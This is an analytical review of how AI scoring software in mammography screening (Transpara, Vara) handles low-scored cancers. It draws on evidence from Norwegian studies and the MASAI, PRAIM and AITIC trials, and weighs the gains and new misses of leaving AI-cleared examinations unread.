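A review of screen-detected cancers aims to explain their low scores. In *How do AI markings on screening mammograms correspond to cancer location?*, Koch, Larsen and colleagues (2024) re-examined 24 cancers from the Stavanger sample that Transpara 1.7 had scored between 1 and 7. Four radiologists who knew the outcome rated them on the usual Norwegian five-point scale. They gave five cancers a 3 or 4 and counted these as visible lesions that the AI had missed. They rated 14 as probably benign and the remaining five as normal.

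Yet screening had caught all 24 cancers, so counting only the five "visible" ones would greatly understate what human reading had achieved. Retrospective judgements can therefore be wrong in either direction. The original radiologists may have relied on changes from earlier mammograms, as 14 of the 24 cancers were new lesions and another five were asymmetries that had developed since.

An older study made the software look much worse. Lång, Dustler and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying normal mammograms in a large screening population using artificial intelligence*, ran Transpara 1.4 on 9,581 Swedish mammograms, which included 68 screen-detected cancers. The software gave scores of 1 to 5 to 53% of the examinations, including seven of the cancers. A panel of three radiologists judged six of the seven clearly visible. All six were spiculated masses, the classic appearance of breast cancer,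 and the researchers could not explain why the AI had scored them low. The seventh did not show on the mammogram, and radiologists had recalled the woman because of an enlarged lymph node. Three of the seven were small tubular cancers, a type with an excellent prognosis, but three others measured 20 mm, and one of those was grade 3.

Later versions place far fewer cancers in that range. In the Norwegian data of Larsen and colleagues, just under half of the examinations scored 1 to 5. These included 17 of 737 screen-detected cancers (2.3%) with version 1.7 and four (0.5%) with version 2.1, compared with 10.3% in the 2020 Swedish study. The drop from the Swedish figure is uncertain because the populations differ and the Swedish figure is based on only seven cancers (95% confidence interval 5% to 20%). The drop between versions 1.7 and 2.1 is better evidence because both versions scored the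 same mammograms.

Newer versions still miss lesions that people can see. The five visible cancers in the Stavanger review are an example, though they were only about 0.5% of the 949 screen-detected cancers in that sample. In *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues (2026) tested Transpara 1.7.3 on 15,356 women in Germany while two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result. The radiologists' readings led to 105 cancer diagnoses, and the AI had scored four of those cancers between 2 and 7. One was a low-grade in situ cancer. The other three were fast-dividing triple-negative tumours that looked like plain white patches. None of the four had spread to the lymph nodes, but a delay could be harmful with cancers of this kind.

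With version 2.1, the tomosynthesis review found one obvious cancer with a low score and another with a misleading score of 8. That score kept the mammogram out of the band, but the AI had marked the wrong place. The tumour was grade 3 and measured 18 mm when doctors diagnosed it the following year.

### What low-scored cancers look like

Two Norwegian studies recorded the appearance of invasive screen-detected cancers, so we can calculate how often each type scored low. In the table, a low score means the 70% band for Vara but any score below 10 for Transpara, a range that covers about 90% of examinations.

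| Appearance | Vara, 70% band | Transpara 1.7, below 10 | Transpara 2.1, below 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distortion (tissue pulled out of shape) | 7 of 160 (4.4%) | 5 of 28 (18%) | 3 of 28 (11%) |
| Asymmetry | 29 of 709 (4.1%) | 15 of 96 (16%) | 5 of 96 (5%) |
| Mass without spikes | 26 of 819 (3.2%) | 24 of 95 (25%) | 14 of 95 (15%) |
| Spiculated mass | 18 of 2,021 (0.9%) | 25 of 245 (10%) | 12 of 245 (5%) |
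| Mass with calcifications | 2 of 373 (0.5%) | 0 of 47 | 0 of 47 |
| Calcifications alone | 1 of 516 (0.2%) | 1 of 57 (2%) | 2 of 57 (4%) |

Both systems rarely gave low scores to cancers with calcifications, the bright specks of calcium that often mark in situ disease. In the 2020 Swedish study, no cancers that showed mainly as calcifications got low scores. Asymmetries, distortions and masses without spikes got low scores more often. Version 2.1 of Transpara improved most on asymmetries, but masses without spikes were still the most likely to score below 10.

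Lesions that are hard for AI may also be hard for radiologists. *Evaluation of an Artificial Intelligence System for Detection of Invasive Lobular Carcinoma* tested AI on a cancer type that often leaves only subtle signs. The system found all 34 lesions with calcifications but only 55% of the 22 distortions. But in the German study, the AI detected 33 of 36 cancers with distortion, while an average radiologist detected 24. The AI and radiologists performed about equally on plain densities, which included the three low-scored triple-negative tumours.

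Breast density does not reliably predict which cancers will score low. Six of the seven women in the 2020 study had dense breasts, but 18 of the 24 women in the Stavanger review were in the two least dense categories. Bergan and colleagues found that screen-detected cancers in fatty breasts were, if anything, more likely to score below 10. In the Swiss data, however, interval cancers scored higher in less dense breasts.

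There is less evidence on whether the imaging method matters. The Stavanger researchers also reviewed 120 interval cancers that had the top score on ordinary mammograms. In 37 of them, the AI had marked the right place although the reviewers classed the cancer as a true negative. The tomosynthesis review found only one such case among 46 interval cancers, but it used different software, so the imaging may not explain the difference. RSNA's *AI Catches One-Third of Interval Breast Cancers Missed at Screening* describes another system that correctly located nearly a third of interval cancers on earlier tomosynthesis images. A low-score band may also contain no screen-detected cancers. *Frequency and characteristics of errors by artificial intelligence (AI)*, by Zeng, Houssami and colleagues (2024), reports a Spanish sample in which all 13 cancers with scores up to 7 were interval cancers.

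### How many could human reading recover?

In Vara's 70% band, double reading found 107 of the 732 cancers, or 15%. It is much less certain how many of the other 625, which were interval cancers, a person could have found. If one in 20 was an obvious miss, as in the tomosynthesis review, an ideal reader would have found about 30 more. If the share was one in five, an ideal reader would have found about 125 more. One in five is roughly the share in the tomosynthesis review when significant minimal signs are also counted, and among Swiss interval cancers with scores below 50. Under these assumptions, a person could have found between about a fifth and a third of all cancers in the band, including the 107.

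Even that range understates the uncertainty. The higher tomosynthesis figure is based on four cancers out of 19 (95% confidence interval 6% to 46%). None of these reviews used Vara, and the range assumes a reader who does better than the programme's original two. If the choice is between leaving the band unread and continuing with ordinary double reading, 15% is the better estimate of what reading it would recover.

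## The Swedish MASAI trial: every examination still read by a person

The Norwegian counts and most of the later reviews used readings by radiologists who had not seen an AI score. In MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), radiologists knew the score when they read, so the trial can show how people perform when they know that software has rated an examination as probably normal. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomised 105,934 women, mostly aged 40 to 74, at four screening sites in southwest Sweden. Of the women who came for screening, 172 opted out.

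### One reader or two

A computer randomly assigned each examination to a group after the radiographer took the images. In the control group, two radiologists read every examination without AI. In the AI group, Transpara 1.7 scored each examination from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10.

Radiologists saw the score in their worklist and on the image monitor. The software marked suspicious spots only on examinations scoring 8 or above, and radiologists were to read the images before switching the marks on. It separately flagged the most suspicious 1% of examinations, and radiologists were instructed to recall those women unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. If the software failed to produce a score, the examination got ordinary double reading.

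At least one person read every examination in both groups. In the AI group, 92% of examinations had one reader instead of two. Examinations with a score of 10 still had two readers, and their share of all initial readings rose from about 7% to 13%. MASAI therefore tested using fewer human readings and shifting them towards suspicious cases. It did not test what happens when no person reads the examinations that the AI confidently rates as normal.

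### Six cancers that the AI had scored as low risk

In 2023, Lång and colleagues published a safety analysis of roughly the first 80,000 women. Radiologists had found 244 cancers in the AI group with 46,345 readings, and 203 in the control group with 83,231 readings. Nearly all of the 44.3% reduction in readings came from omitting second readings.

The researchers had decided in advance that the trial could stop if the AI group's detection rate was no higher than 3 per 1,000 women. The actual rate was 6.1, against 5.1 in the control group, so they judged the method safe. But the 208 cancers found in examinations scored 10 amount to 5.2 per 1,000 women in the AI group, so the trial would have passed this test even if radiologists had missed every cancer in lower-scored examinations.

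The analysis also broke down the AI group's results by score, which is more useful here:

| AI score | Radiologists | Examinations | Women recalled | Cancers found | Share of recalled women with cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 7 | One | 30,464 | 259 | 6 | 2% |
| 8 and 9 | One | 6,351 | 181 | 30 | 17% |
| 10 | Two | 2,875 | 416 | 208 | 50% |
| No score | Two | 306 | 5 | 0 | 0% |

The AI was confidently wrong about the six cancers with scores of 1 to 7, and the programme caught them because a person was still responsible for each examination. These were also recoverable misses. They did not cluster near the cutoff, with one cancer at each of the scores 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 and 7.

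A radiologist may not have seen all six cancers on the X-ray. The Swedish programme also recalls women who report a symptom such as a lump, unless the mammogram is safely normal. Symptoms accounted for 114 of the 440 recalls among women with scores of 1 to 9, but only 11 of the 416 among women with a score of 10. Lång and colleagues did not report how the six cancers were found. If symptoms led to the detection of some, the radiologist contributed information that the image software never had, and a programme that stopped reading the band would need another way to act on reported symptoms.

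The rate of 0.2 per 1,000 is based on only six cancers, so its 95% confidence interval is wide, from roughly 0.07 to 0.43. The first reader in the Norwegian simulation found 0.31 per 1,000 in the same score range, which falls within that interval. The Swedish rate may be lower partly because screening there starts at 40, when breast cancer is less common. At the Norwegian ratio, a second reader would have found about one more cancer in MASAI.

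The band was also larger than the software was designed to produce. In MASAI, 21% of examinations scored 1 instead of the intended 10%, and 76% scored 1 to 7 instead of the intended 70%.

Leaving these 30,464 examinations unread, an option that German and Spanish researchers have studied, would have increased the reduction in readings from 44% to about 81%. Radiologists would have found 238 cancers instead of 244, still more than the 203 in the control group. In addition, 253 healthy women would have avoided a recall, or 42 for each additional cancer missed. These figures make a reasonable case for going further than MASAI did, but they include only cancers found at screening.

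### More cancers found at screening

Across the whole trial, radiologists found 338 cancers among 53,043 women in the AI group and 262 among 52,872 in the control group (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025, *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*). The detection rate was 29% higher in the AI group (95% confidence interval 9% to 51%). False alarms were almost equal, with 772 in the AI group and 765 in the control group. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that the 20% increase in the earlier safety analysis fell just short of statistical significance.

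Most of the additional cancers were small invasive tumours that had not reached the lymph nodes. The AI group also had more triple-negative cancers, 16 against 6, so the gain was not confined to slow-growing disease. It had more in situ cancers too, 68 against 45, but none of that increase was in the lowest grade, which is the least likely to cause harm.

Invasive lobular cancer was an exception. Radiologists found 31 cases in the AI group and 40 in the control group, a gap that could easily be due to chance (the 95% confidence interval runs from 52% fewer cases with AI to 23% more). Hernström and colleagues considered whether these tumours tend to get low AI scores, but an earlier retrospective study did not support that explanation.

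The gain in detection appears to have grown during the trial. Subtracting the safety analysis from the final totals leaves about 13,000 women in each group, with 94 cancers in the AI group and 59 in the control group. Hernström and colleagues suggest that radiologists were learning to work with the software and perhaps trusting it more. The growth could also be due to chance. If trust did increase, it may have helped radiologists find cancers in high-scored examinations while making them less careful with low-scored ones.

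### Interval cancers: 82 against 93

The trial's main outcome was the rate of interval cancers over two years of follow-up. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reported 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group (82 cancers) and 1.76 per 1,000 in the control group (93 cancers), a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18).

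MASAI was a non-inferiority trial, which tests whether a new method is worse than the old one by more than a margin set in advance. The researchers chose a margin of 20% by weighing a possible rise in interval cancers against the saving in readings. In a group of this size, 20% means about 19 additional interval cancers. The upper end of the confidence interval was an 18% increase, just inside the margin, so the trial showed that the AI method was non-inferior.

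The trial did not show that AI reduces interval cancers, because the confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more. If the two methods were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least this large about four times in ten (p = 0.41). *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact* (Hall, 2026) quotes Gommers and colleagues' statement that the study "was not powered to show superiority".

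Much of the coverage nevertheless treated the 12% reduction in interval cancers as an established effect. AusDoc's headline was *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*. The introduction to Hall's interviews with three American radiologists, *Leading Breast Radiologists Discuss the Recent Lancet Study on AI* (2026), refers to "significant decreases" in interval cancer rates, which is wrong if "significant" has its statistical meaning. In Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women shows that AI improves* (2026), the Barcelona radiologist Ignacio Miranda Gómez calls the reduction clinically relevant. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, by an expert panel, is more careful and describes it as nonsignificant. The 12% figure is the trial's best single estimate, and a true reduction is plausible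 given the rise in detection, but the trial has not demonstrated one.

The result also met the non-inferiority margin only narrowly. Repeating the calculation with 84 interval cancers in the AI group instead of 82 moves the upper end of the confidence interval to 1.21, outside the margin. In the first part of the trial alone, single readers found six cancers in examinations scored 1 to 7. If nobody had read those examinations and two of the six cancers had been diagnosed before the next screen, MASAI would not have shown non-inferiority. Leaving examinations with these scores unread might still be acceptable, but a programme that does so cannot cite MASAI's non-inferiority result in support.

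### Higher sensitivity without a clear fall in interval cancers

Sensitivity was significantly higher with AI, at 80.5% against 73.8% (p = 0.031), while specificity was 98.5% in both groups. The higher sensitivity is compatible with the uncertain result for interval cancers because sensitivity also depends on the cancers found at screening, which were 338 of 420 in the AI group and 262 of 355 in the control group.

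The AI group had 76 more screen-detected cancers but only 11 fewer interval cancers. If all 76 would otherwise have caused symptoms within two years, there should have been about 76 fewer interval cancers. Some of the gap may be due to chance, because the groups may have started with different numbers of cancers. Apart from that, most of the additional cancers would probably have been found at the next screen or later, or in some cases never. Finding a cancer one round earlier can still be valuable, but that is a different benefit from preventing interval cancers, and the sensitivity figure combines the two.

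Gommers and colleagues also counted the more worrying types of interval cancer:

| Type of interval cancer | AI group | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Invasive | 75 | 89 |
| Larger than 20 mm or otherwise more advanced (stage T2 or above) | 38 | 48 |
| Any invasive subtype except luminal A, which has the best outlook | 43 | 59 |

All three counts are lower in the AI group, and the last is the source of the widely reported "27% fewer aggressive cancers". The researchers presented these figures as descriptive and did not test them as evidence of an effect. The largest gap, 43 against 59, is about 1.6 standard errors, below the usual threshold of about two. The three rows are also not independent evidence, because the same tumour can appear in all of them. Triple-negative cancers, the type overrepresented in Vara's confident-normal band, accounted for 12 interval cancers in the AI group and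 16 in the control group, too few to support any conclusion about that type.

### How many of the 82 had low scores?

We found no breakdown of MASAI's interval cancers by AI score, so we cannot say how many women in the AI group had a low score, were cleared by a single radiologist, and were then diagnosed with cancer before their next screen.

In the three Norwegian samples, which were scored by the same version of Transpara, 31% to 36% of interval cancers had scores of 1 to 7. As a rough guess, the same share in MASAI would be about 25 to 29 of the 82. Koch and colleagues also found that 122 of 305 interval cancers (40%) had a score of 10. In MASAI, the share scoring 10 may be smaller and the low-scored share larger, because radiologists who saw the scores and marks probably caught some high-scored cancers of the kind the Norwegian readers missed.

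The overall total could also hide opposite effects. Suppose that single readers who saw a low score missed ten cancers that double reading would have caught, while the AI's marks on high-scored examinations led radiologists to find 21 others before they became interval cancers. The AI group would then have 11 fewer interval cancers, as observed, even though review of the confident-normal band had become worse. No published evidence suggests this happened, but the overall rate is consistent with it.

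A breakdown would also show what happened to the women whose flags the radiologists dismissed. In the safety analysis, the software flagged 490 examinations as the most suspicious 1%. Radiologists recalled 189 of these women, and 136 had cancer. They cleared the other 301, despite the instruction to recall all but obvious false alarms. Most of those decisions were presumably right, but the number of these women who later had an interval cancer is unknown.

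Kristina Lång, who leads the trial, says in Allegretto's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload* that her team is reviewing the interval cancers to see which were visible at screening. The team is also running the same software on the control group's examinations. This will let it compare the two groups directly within each score band and check whether two radiologists without AI found more of the low-scored cancers than one radiologist who knew the score.

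### Bias by design

MASAI's designers showed radiologists the AI's score from the start because they expected it to bias them in a useful way. Many researchers instead hide the AI's result until a radiologist has formed an opinion, to limit automation bias. Lång and colleagues reasoned that radiologists who know how much more common cancer is at high scores than at low ones will raise their threshold for recall at low scores, so fewer healthy women are recalled, and lower it at high scores, so more cancers are found.

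A radiologist who raises the bar for recall when the AI is confident that an examination is normal will recall fewer healthy women but also dismiss more of the faint cancers. The research that Lång and colleagues cite for this effect is about how people miss cancers more often when cancer is rare. In MASAI, the single reader was the only safeguard against a confident but wrong low score, and the design encouraged that reader to expect no cancer.

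Lång and colleagues concluded that showing the scores had not caused harmful automation bias, because the false-positive rate was 1.5% in both groups. That rate can show whether radiologists relied too much on high scores, but not whether they relied too much on low ones. An unchanged overall rate could also hide fewer false positives at low scores and more at high scores, which is what the hypothesis predicts. Radiologists recalled 259 women with scores of 1 to 7, including 34 with a score of 1, which is some evidence that they did not simply accept low scores. The researchers warned that good results could lead radiologists to rely too heavily on AI over time.

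### One reading unit and one combined method

The women came from four sites, but a single unit in Malmö read all the mammograms. Sixteen radiologists took part, 14 with more than five years' experience in breast imaging, and only those with more than two years could read alone. Less experienced radiologists might recall more healthy women or defer more readily to a low score. The trial used one brand of mammography machine, and the radiologists recalled only about 2% of women, which is low by international standards. They rolled a die before each session to decide which group to read for, so they knew which group's mammograms they were reading. Two members of the research team, including Lång, were among the readers.

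MASAI measured the combined effect of several differences between the AI group and the control group. In the AI group, most examinations had one reader instead of two, radiologists saw a score for nearly every examination, and the software marked suspicious areas on about a quarter of examinations. The marks may account for most of the extra cancers found, while single reading caused a few to be missed. Alternatively, the scores may account for most of the extra cancers. A third group, with two readers and the same AI support, would have helped to separate these effects. The software showed no marks on examinations scored 1 to 7, so any change there must come from single reading or from knowing the score.

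Results so far cover one screening round. Wendie Berg, one of the radiologists in Hall's interviews, said it is unclear whether the benefits will last. The first round with a more sensitive method tends to find a backlog of cancers that earlier screening missed, so later rounds may bring a smaller gain.

Many Swedish regions have begun using AI in screening (Lund University, *AI support in breast cancer screening*). Larger trials will test whether the results hold elsewhere. In England, the EDITH trial is assessing mammograms at 30 sites (The Citizen, *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial*, 2026) and will invite nearly 700,000 women (The Cancer Letter, *NHS launches world's largest AI-assisted breast cancer screening trial*, 2026). PRISM, an American trial of 400,000 women, uses Transpara (Topol, *Why All Mammograms Should Incorporate A.I*). In the United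 States, a single radiologist normally reads each mammogram, so there is no second reader to remove.

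## Germany and Spain: leaving the confident normals unread

At least one radiologist read every examination in MASAI. PRAIM in Germany and AITIC in Spain looked at what a programme would lose if nobody read the examinations that AI confidently called normal. PRAIM calculated this after radiologists had read everything. In AITIC, software cleared nearly 20,000 examinations with no human reading, while a parallel standard double reading of the same images showed what it had missed. Both studies found more cancers with AI than without it, but in both, human readers also found cancers in the examinations that the AI had confidently called normal.

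### A trade built into the thresholds

The German software grew out of the decision-referral study by Leibig and colleagues, which used almost 1.2 million examinations from eight German screening sites. At the two sites that were new to the model, an AI deciding every case did worse than the average single radiologist. The AI flagged 84.6% of the cancers and cleared 91.3% of healthy women, while the radiologist flagged 87.2% and cleared 93.4%. But the AI outperformed the radiologist on examinations it scored very low or very high, so the researchers let it decide only those and left the rest to a radiologist. Together, the AI and radiologist flagged 89.8% of the cancers and cleared 94.3% of healthy women, and the AI correctly cleared 63.0% of examinations by itself.

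This arrangement leads to some new misses by design. The researchers set the lower threshold so that 97% of known cancers scored above it, which puts the other 3% in the group that nobody reads. The upper threshold, the safety net, has to make up for these misses by catching cancers that the radiologist overlooks. The next table compares four settings of the lower threshold, all with the same safety net, with one unaided radiologist.

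| Cancers the lower threshold was set to let through | Examinations correctly cleared by AI | Change in sensitivity (points) | Change in specificity (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 73.8% | +1.0 | +1.8 |
| 3% | 63.0% | +2.6 | +1.0 |
| 2% | 53.1% | +3.5 | +0.3 |
| 1% | 44.5% | +3.8 | −0.1 |

The total number of cancers detected did not fall, even though one cancer in 20 went into the unread group. A programme that looked only at that total would have no reason to notice those cancers.

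Two features of the simulation limit how far its results apply to real screening. It assumed that radiologists would accept every safety-net alert. It also compared the AI with one radiologist, using only cancers that double reading had found, so the other reader had already caught any cancer the safety net added. A live test was needed to find out whether alerts add anything when two people read each mammogram.

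### PRAIM: radiologists chose when to use the AI

Eisemann and colleagues ran that test at 12 German screening sites between July 2021 and February 2023, with 461,818 women and 119 radiologists. Vara's "normal" tags appeared in the worklist, and radiologists could open a list of tagged examinations and go through them one after another. They still read every examination, and saw a safety-net alert only after calling an examination unsuspicious.

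The readers also chose, for each examination, whether to use Vara's viewer or their usual software. An examination counted towards the AI group if at least one of its two readers filed a report in Vara's viewer. This group included 260,739 women, and for well over half of them only one reader had used the viewer. The remaining 201,079 women formed the control group.

This freedom skewed the comparison. Eisemann and colleagues learned from users during the study that some radiologists read the examinations tagged normal in Vara's viewer, then switched to their usual software for the rest. They switched because consensus conferences ran more smoothly when everyone had used the same viewer, and because Vara's at first could not enlarge all four images together. As a result, 59.4% of examinations in the AI group were tagged normal, against 53.3% in the control group, so the AI group had a smaller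 share of suspicious mammograms.

The researchers dropped their original analysis and instead weighted the examinations so that the two groups matched in which radiologists read them and how many were tagged normal. Before weighting, the cancer detection rate was 6.4 per 1,000 in the AI group and 6.0 in the control group. After weighting, the rates were 6.7 and 5.7, making detection 17.6% higher in the AI group (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). Recall rates were similar, at 37.4 per 1,000 in the AI group and 38.3 in the control group.

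Much of the estimate therefore depends on the weighting. As a check, the researchers repeated the analysis with a placebo in place of the AI. They found a difference of 0.8%, close to the zero expected, but the interval ran from −9.9% to 11.6%. The AI group may still have started with slightly more cancer than the weighting allowed for. Among examinations without a normal tag, 3.7% in the AI group scored high enough for the safety net, against 3.3% in the control group. Vara paid for the study and helped design it and write it up.

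Most of the additional cancers were early. In situ disease rose from 0.8 to 1.4 per 1,000, while the rise in invasive cancer, from 4.8 to 5.2, could be due to chance. The AI group had fewer grade 3 cancers detected, 0.6 per 1,000 against 0.8, and the confidence interval only just excludes no difference. With more than a dozen such comparisons, one could easily stand out by chance, and the grade was missing more often in the AI group. Still, a method that finds more cancer overall should not find less of the most aggressive kind, so the result needs checking elsewhere.

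### What readers found among the tagged normals

Vara scored the control group's mammograms too, so it is possible to compare what radiologists found among "normal" examinations with and without its viewer.

| Examinations tagged as normal | AI group | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 154,891 | 107,164 |
| Sent to a consensus conference | 8,032 (5.2%) | 5,454 (5.1%) |
| Women recalled | 1,905 (1.2%) | 1,162 (1.1%) |
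| Women biopsied | 82 | 86 |
| Cancers found | 20 | 25 |
| Cancers per 1,000 | 0.13 | 0.23 |

These 45 cancers were 1.6% of all those found in the study, or one for every 5,800 tagged examinations. Eisemann and colleagues describe one from the AI group. Both radiologists were using Vara's viewer and overruled its tag because they saw a mass, which turned out to be a grade 2 invasive cancer. It measured 9 mm before treatment and had not spread to the lymph nodes.

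At the control group's rate, readers in the AI group would have found 36 cancers among the tagged examinations instead of 20. Automation bias is an obvious possible explanation, since radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on a tagged examination and 30 seconds on an unclassified one. Yet they sent tagged examinations to conference, and recalled the women, at least as often as the control readers did, which would be unlikely if they had simply accepted the tags. Their recalls were less accurate, with cancer in 1.0% of the women recalled, compared with 2.2% in the control group.

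The gap is about two standard errors, so chance could nearly account for it, and it may also reflect radiologists switching software. A reader who noticed something odd on a tagged mammogram may have moved to the other viewer to examine and report it, which would have shifted the cancer into the control group. Some control readers had also seen the tag in the worklist before they switched. PRAIM therefore doesn't show whether the tag made readers miss cancers. Its results do suggest that 20 may understate what human readers can find in this band, because the readers behind that figure had just seen that the AI tagged the exams as normal.

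### Taking the readers away on paper

After the study, the researchers recalculated the results as if nobody had read the tagged examinations (56.7% of the total), counting each one in the AI group as negative and leaving the control group unchanged. Detection was still 16.7% higher than in the control group (95% confidence interval 4.9% to 29.9%). Recalls were 15.0% lower and consensus conferences 19.4% lower.

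The advantage barely shrinks because few cancers are lost. If nobody read the examinations tagged as normal, the AI group would lose 20 of its 1,679 cancers (1.2%). The 204 cancers (12.2%) found through the safety net would still be found, because an examination cannot be classed as both confidently normal and confidently suspicious. The comparison is also fair to double reading, because the control group's total still includes the 25 cancers its readers found among tagged examinations. It assumes that radiologists would have read the remaining mammograms the same way if those were all they saw.

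The figure of 204 probably overstates what the safety net added. Eisemann and colleagues write that these cancers would otherwise have been missed, but an alert goes to one radiologist, and the second reader might have flagged some of them anyway. The 204 amount to 0.8 per 1,000 women, while the weighted estimate of the whole gain is 1.0 per 1,000, with an interval from 0.3 to 1.7. The safety net may therefore have added most of the 204, or fewer than half. In one clear example of an added detection, neither reader had noticed a distortion in the right breast until the alert appeared, and both then changed their assessment. The woman had an invasive cancer that measured 19 mm at surgery.

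So the 16.7% largely measures the safety net, and a programme could keep the alerts while continuing to read the normals. *Strategies for integrating artificial intelligence into mammography screening programmes* provides further evidence that the two parts are separate. In it, Fisches and colleagues simulated seven ways of using a later version of Vara on past examinations from Germany, the UK and Sweden. On the German data, decision referral applied to the whole programme raised detection from 6.32 to 6.85 per 1,000 and cut reading by 84%. Of the seven strategies, only normal triage alone showed no potential to improve detection or recall.

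### Interval cancers in Germany

PRAIM has so far reported only cancers found at screening. The researchers waited at least 200 days after each examination, long enough to document a diagnosis that follows a recall but far short of a two-year screening interval. They plan a longer follow-up to cover interval cancers. Hovda and colleagues, who also used Vara, found about 0.7 interval cancers per 1,000 in the lowest-scoring half of their Norwegian examinations. If the rate was similar among the German women tagged as normal, somewhat under 200 of them would have had an interval cancer, compared with the 45 whose cancers radiologists found at screening.

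The safety net might prevent some interval cancers elsewhere in the programme. *AI-based prevention of interval cancers in a national mammography screening program* tested Vara's AI on the screening mammograms of 2,396 German women who later had an interval cancer. Reviewers had classed 374 of the cancers as false negatives and 468 as showing minimal signs. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of healthy women, the AI found and correctly located 103 of the false negatives and 57 of the cancers with minimal signs, together about 7% of all the interval cancers.

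A simulation summarised by Vara (2026) combined alerts with triage on a sample containing 2,396 interval cancers and 2,105 screen-detected ones. The programme's sensitivity rose 3.9 percentage points from 59.7%, while the AI cleared about half of each radiologist's examinations. The gain is modest, and a live programme may achieve less because the PRAIM radiologists rejected more than half of the alerts they saw.

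### AITIC: two readings of every examination

In Córdoba, Esperanza Elías-Cabot and colleagues tested a screening programme in which no human read the examinations that AI classed as normal. Their trial included 31,301 women aged 50 to 71, screened between March 2022 and January 2024; 17,333 had ordinary digital mammograms and 13,968 had tomosynthesis. According to OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis*, each examination went through two processes in parallel. In one, two radiologists read it without AI. In the other, the AI system Transpara 1.7 scored it. Scores of 1 to 7 counted as normal, and two radiologists read the rest with AI support.

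| | Standard double reading | AI strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Examinations read by people | 31,301 | 11,384 |
| Individual readings | 62,602 | 22,768 |
| Cancers found | 198 | 228 |
| Cancers per 1,000 | 6.3 | 7.3 |
| Women recalled | 4.8% | 5.5% |
| Recalled women who had cancer | 13.2% | 13.2% |

Reading fell by 63.6%. Detection rose by 15.2% (95% confidence interval 6.6% to 24.4%), according to the trial's abstract, reproduced in the Institut national du cancer's *AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis* (2026). Recalls rose by 14.8% (9.0% to 20.6%). Recall clearly failed the non-inferiority test, because even the lower end of that interval is above the 5% rise the researchers had allowed. Allegretto's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* wrongly reports that recall achieved non-inferiority.

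The AI strategy would have recalled about 220 more women, roughly 190 of them healthy, even though the AI had ruled out any recall for nearly two thirds of the women. In the German calculation, recalls fell. One likely reason for the difference is that Córdoba has no arbitration and recalls a woman if either reader wants to, as *Impact of real-life use of artificial intelligence as support for human reading*, an earlier study of the same programme, explains. If the AI makes one reader suspicious, the woman is recalled, whereas a German consensus conference would have discussed the case first.

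### The 24 cancers lost and the 54 gained

Between them, the two strategies found 252 cancers. Both found 174, the AI strategy alone found 54, and standard reading alone found 24. Of those 24, the AI had cleared 11 with scores of 1 to 7. The other 13 had scored 8 or more, so two AI-supported radiologists had read them and decided against a recall.

The 11 cancers were clearly recoverable misses, because ordinary double reading of the same images found them. There was one for every 1,800 examinations cleared, but with only 11 cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from one in 1,000 to one in 3,600. They made up 5.6% of the cancers that standard reading found. An earlier Swedish simulation had suggested that there might be none. According to AuntMinnie's *AI software can cut screening mammography workload*, its researchers concluded that a programme could leave the lowest-scoring 60%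 unread "without missing any cancer that would otherwise have been screen detected", and called for a prospective trial to check this.

The other 13 were not caused by unread examinations. Two pairs of radiologists reading the same mammograms will disagree about some cancers whatever software they use, which accounts for some of the 13 and probably some of the 54. These disagreements should roughly cancel out in the net difference of 30, which is too large to be due to chance.

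Nine of the 11 cleared cancers were in tomosynthesis examinations, although more women had ordinary mammograms. The workload figures for each method imply that the AI cleared about 9,150 tomosynthesis examinations and 10,760 ordinary ones. That is one cleared cancer per 1,000 tomosynthesis examinations and one per 5,400 ordinary ones. If the true rates were equal, a split this uneven would occur by chance about 3% of the time. OncoDaily describes most of the 11 as subtle, and the layered images from tomosynthesis may have let radiologists see faint tumours that the software still scored low.

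Nearly all of the 30 extra cancers were found with ordinary mammography, where the AI strategy detected 1.6 more per 1,000 women. Detection with tomosynthesis stayed about the same, so the women who had it got most of the new misses and almost none of the added detection. In Córdoba, the method depends on which equipment is available, so the women had not chosen which one they got.

The trial cannot show whether the AI strategy would lead to more or fewer interval cancers. Every woman had both readings, and cancers found by either one were diagnosed. Standard reading caught the 11 cancers that the AI cleared, and the AI strategy caught the 54 that standard reading missed, so none of these was left to grow until it caused symptoms. Any interval cancer that does appear will be one that both strategies missed, so the count will be the same for both. Measuring the difference would take separate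 groups of women, as in MASAI. Follow-up of the 19,917 cleared women could still show how many had a cancer that neither the AI nor two radiologists detected.

### Does a net gain excuse new misses?

One argument for leaving these scans unread is that every screening method misses some cancers, and a programme should use the one that misses fewest. Standard reading in Córdoba missed 54 cancers that the AI strategy found, and those women have as strong a claim on the programme as the 11 whose mammograms the AI cleared. Since no woman knows beforehand which group she might belong to, she is better off, on the trial's figures, under a method that finds 228 cancers than under one that finds 198. Vara's *PRAIM* argues similarly from the German figures, noting that detection improved even with more than half of the scans unread. Alexander Katalinic, who led that study and has received consulting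 and speaker fees from Vara, told a meeting covered by AuntMinnieEurope that programmes using AI can justifiably give up human double reading. His position would still leave room for one reader.

The opposing argument, which is stronger, is that the gain did not require the misses. The extra cancers came from alerts and from AI-supported reading of suspicious mammograms, and a programme can use both while a person still reads the normals. In Córdoba, that might have brought the total to as many as 239. Defending the 11 misses by pointing to the 54 gains compares the AI strategy with the old programme, when the better comparison is with the same AI and more human reading. The benefits of leaving the confident normals unread are less work for radiologists and fewer false alarms.

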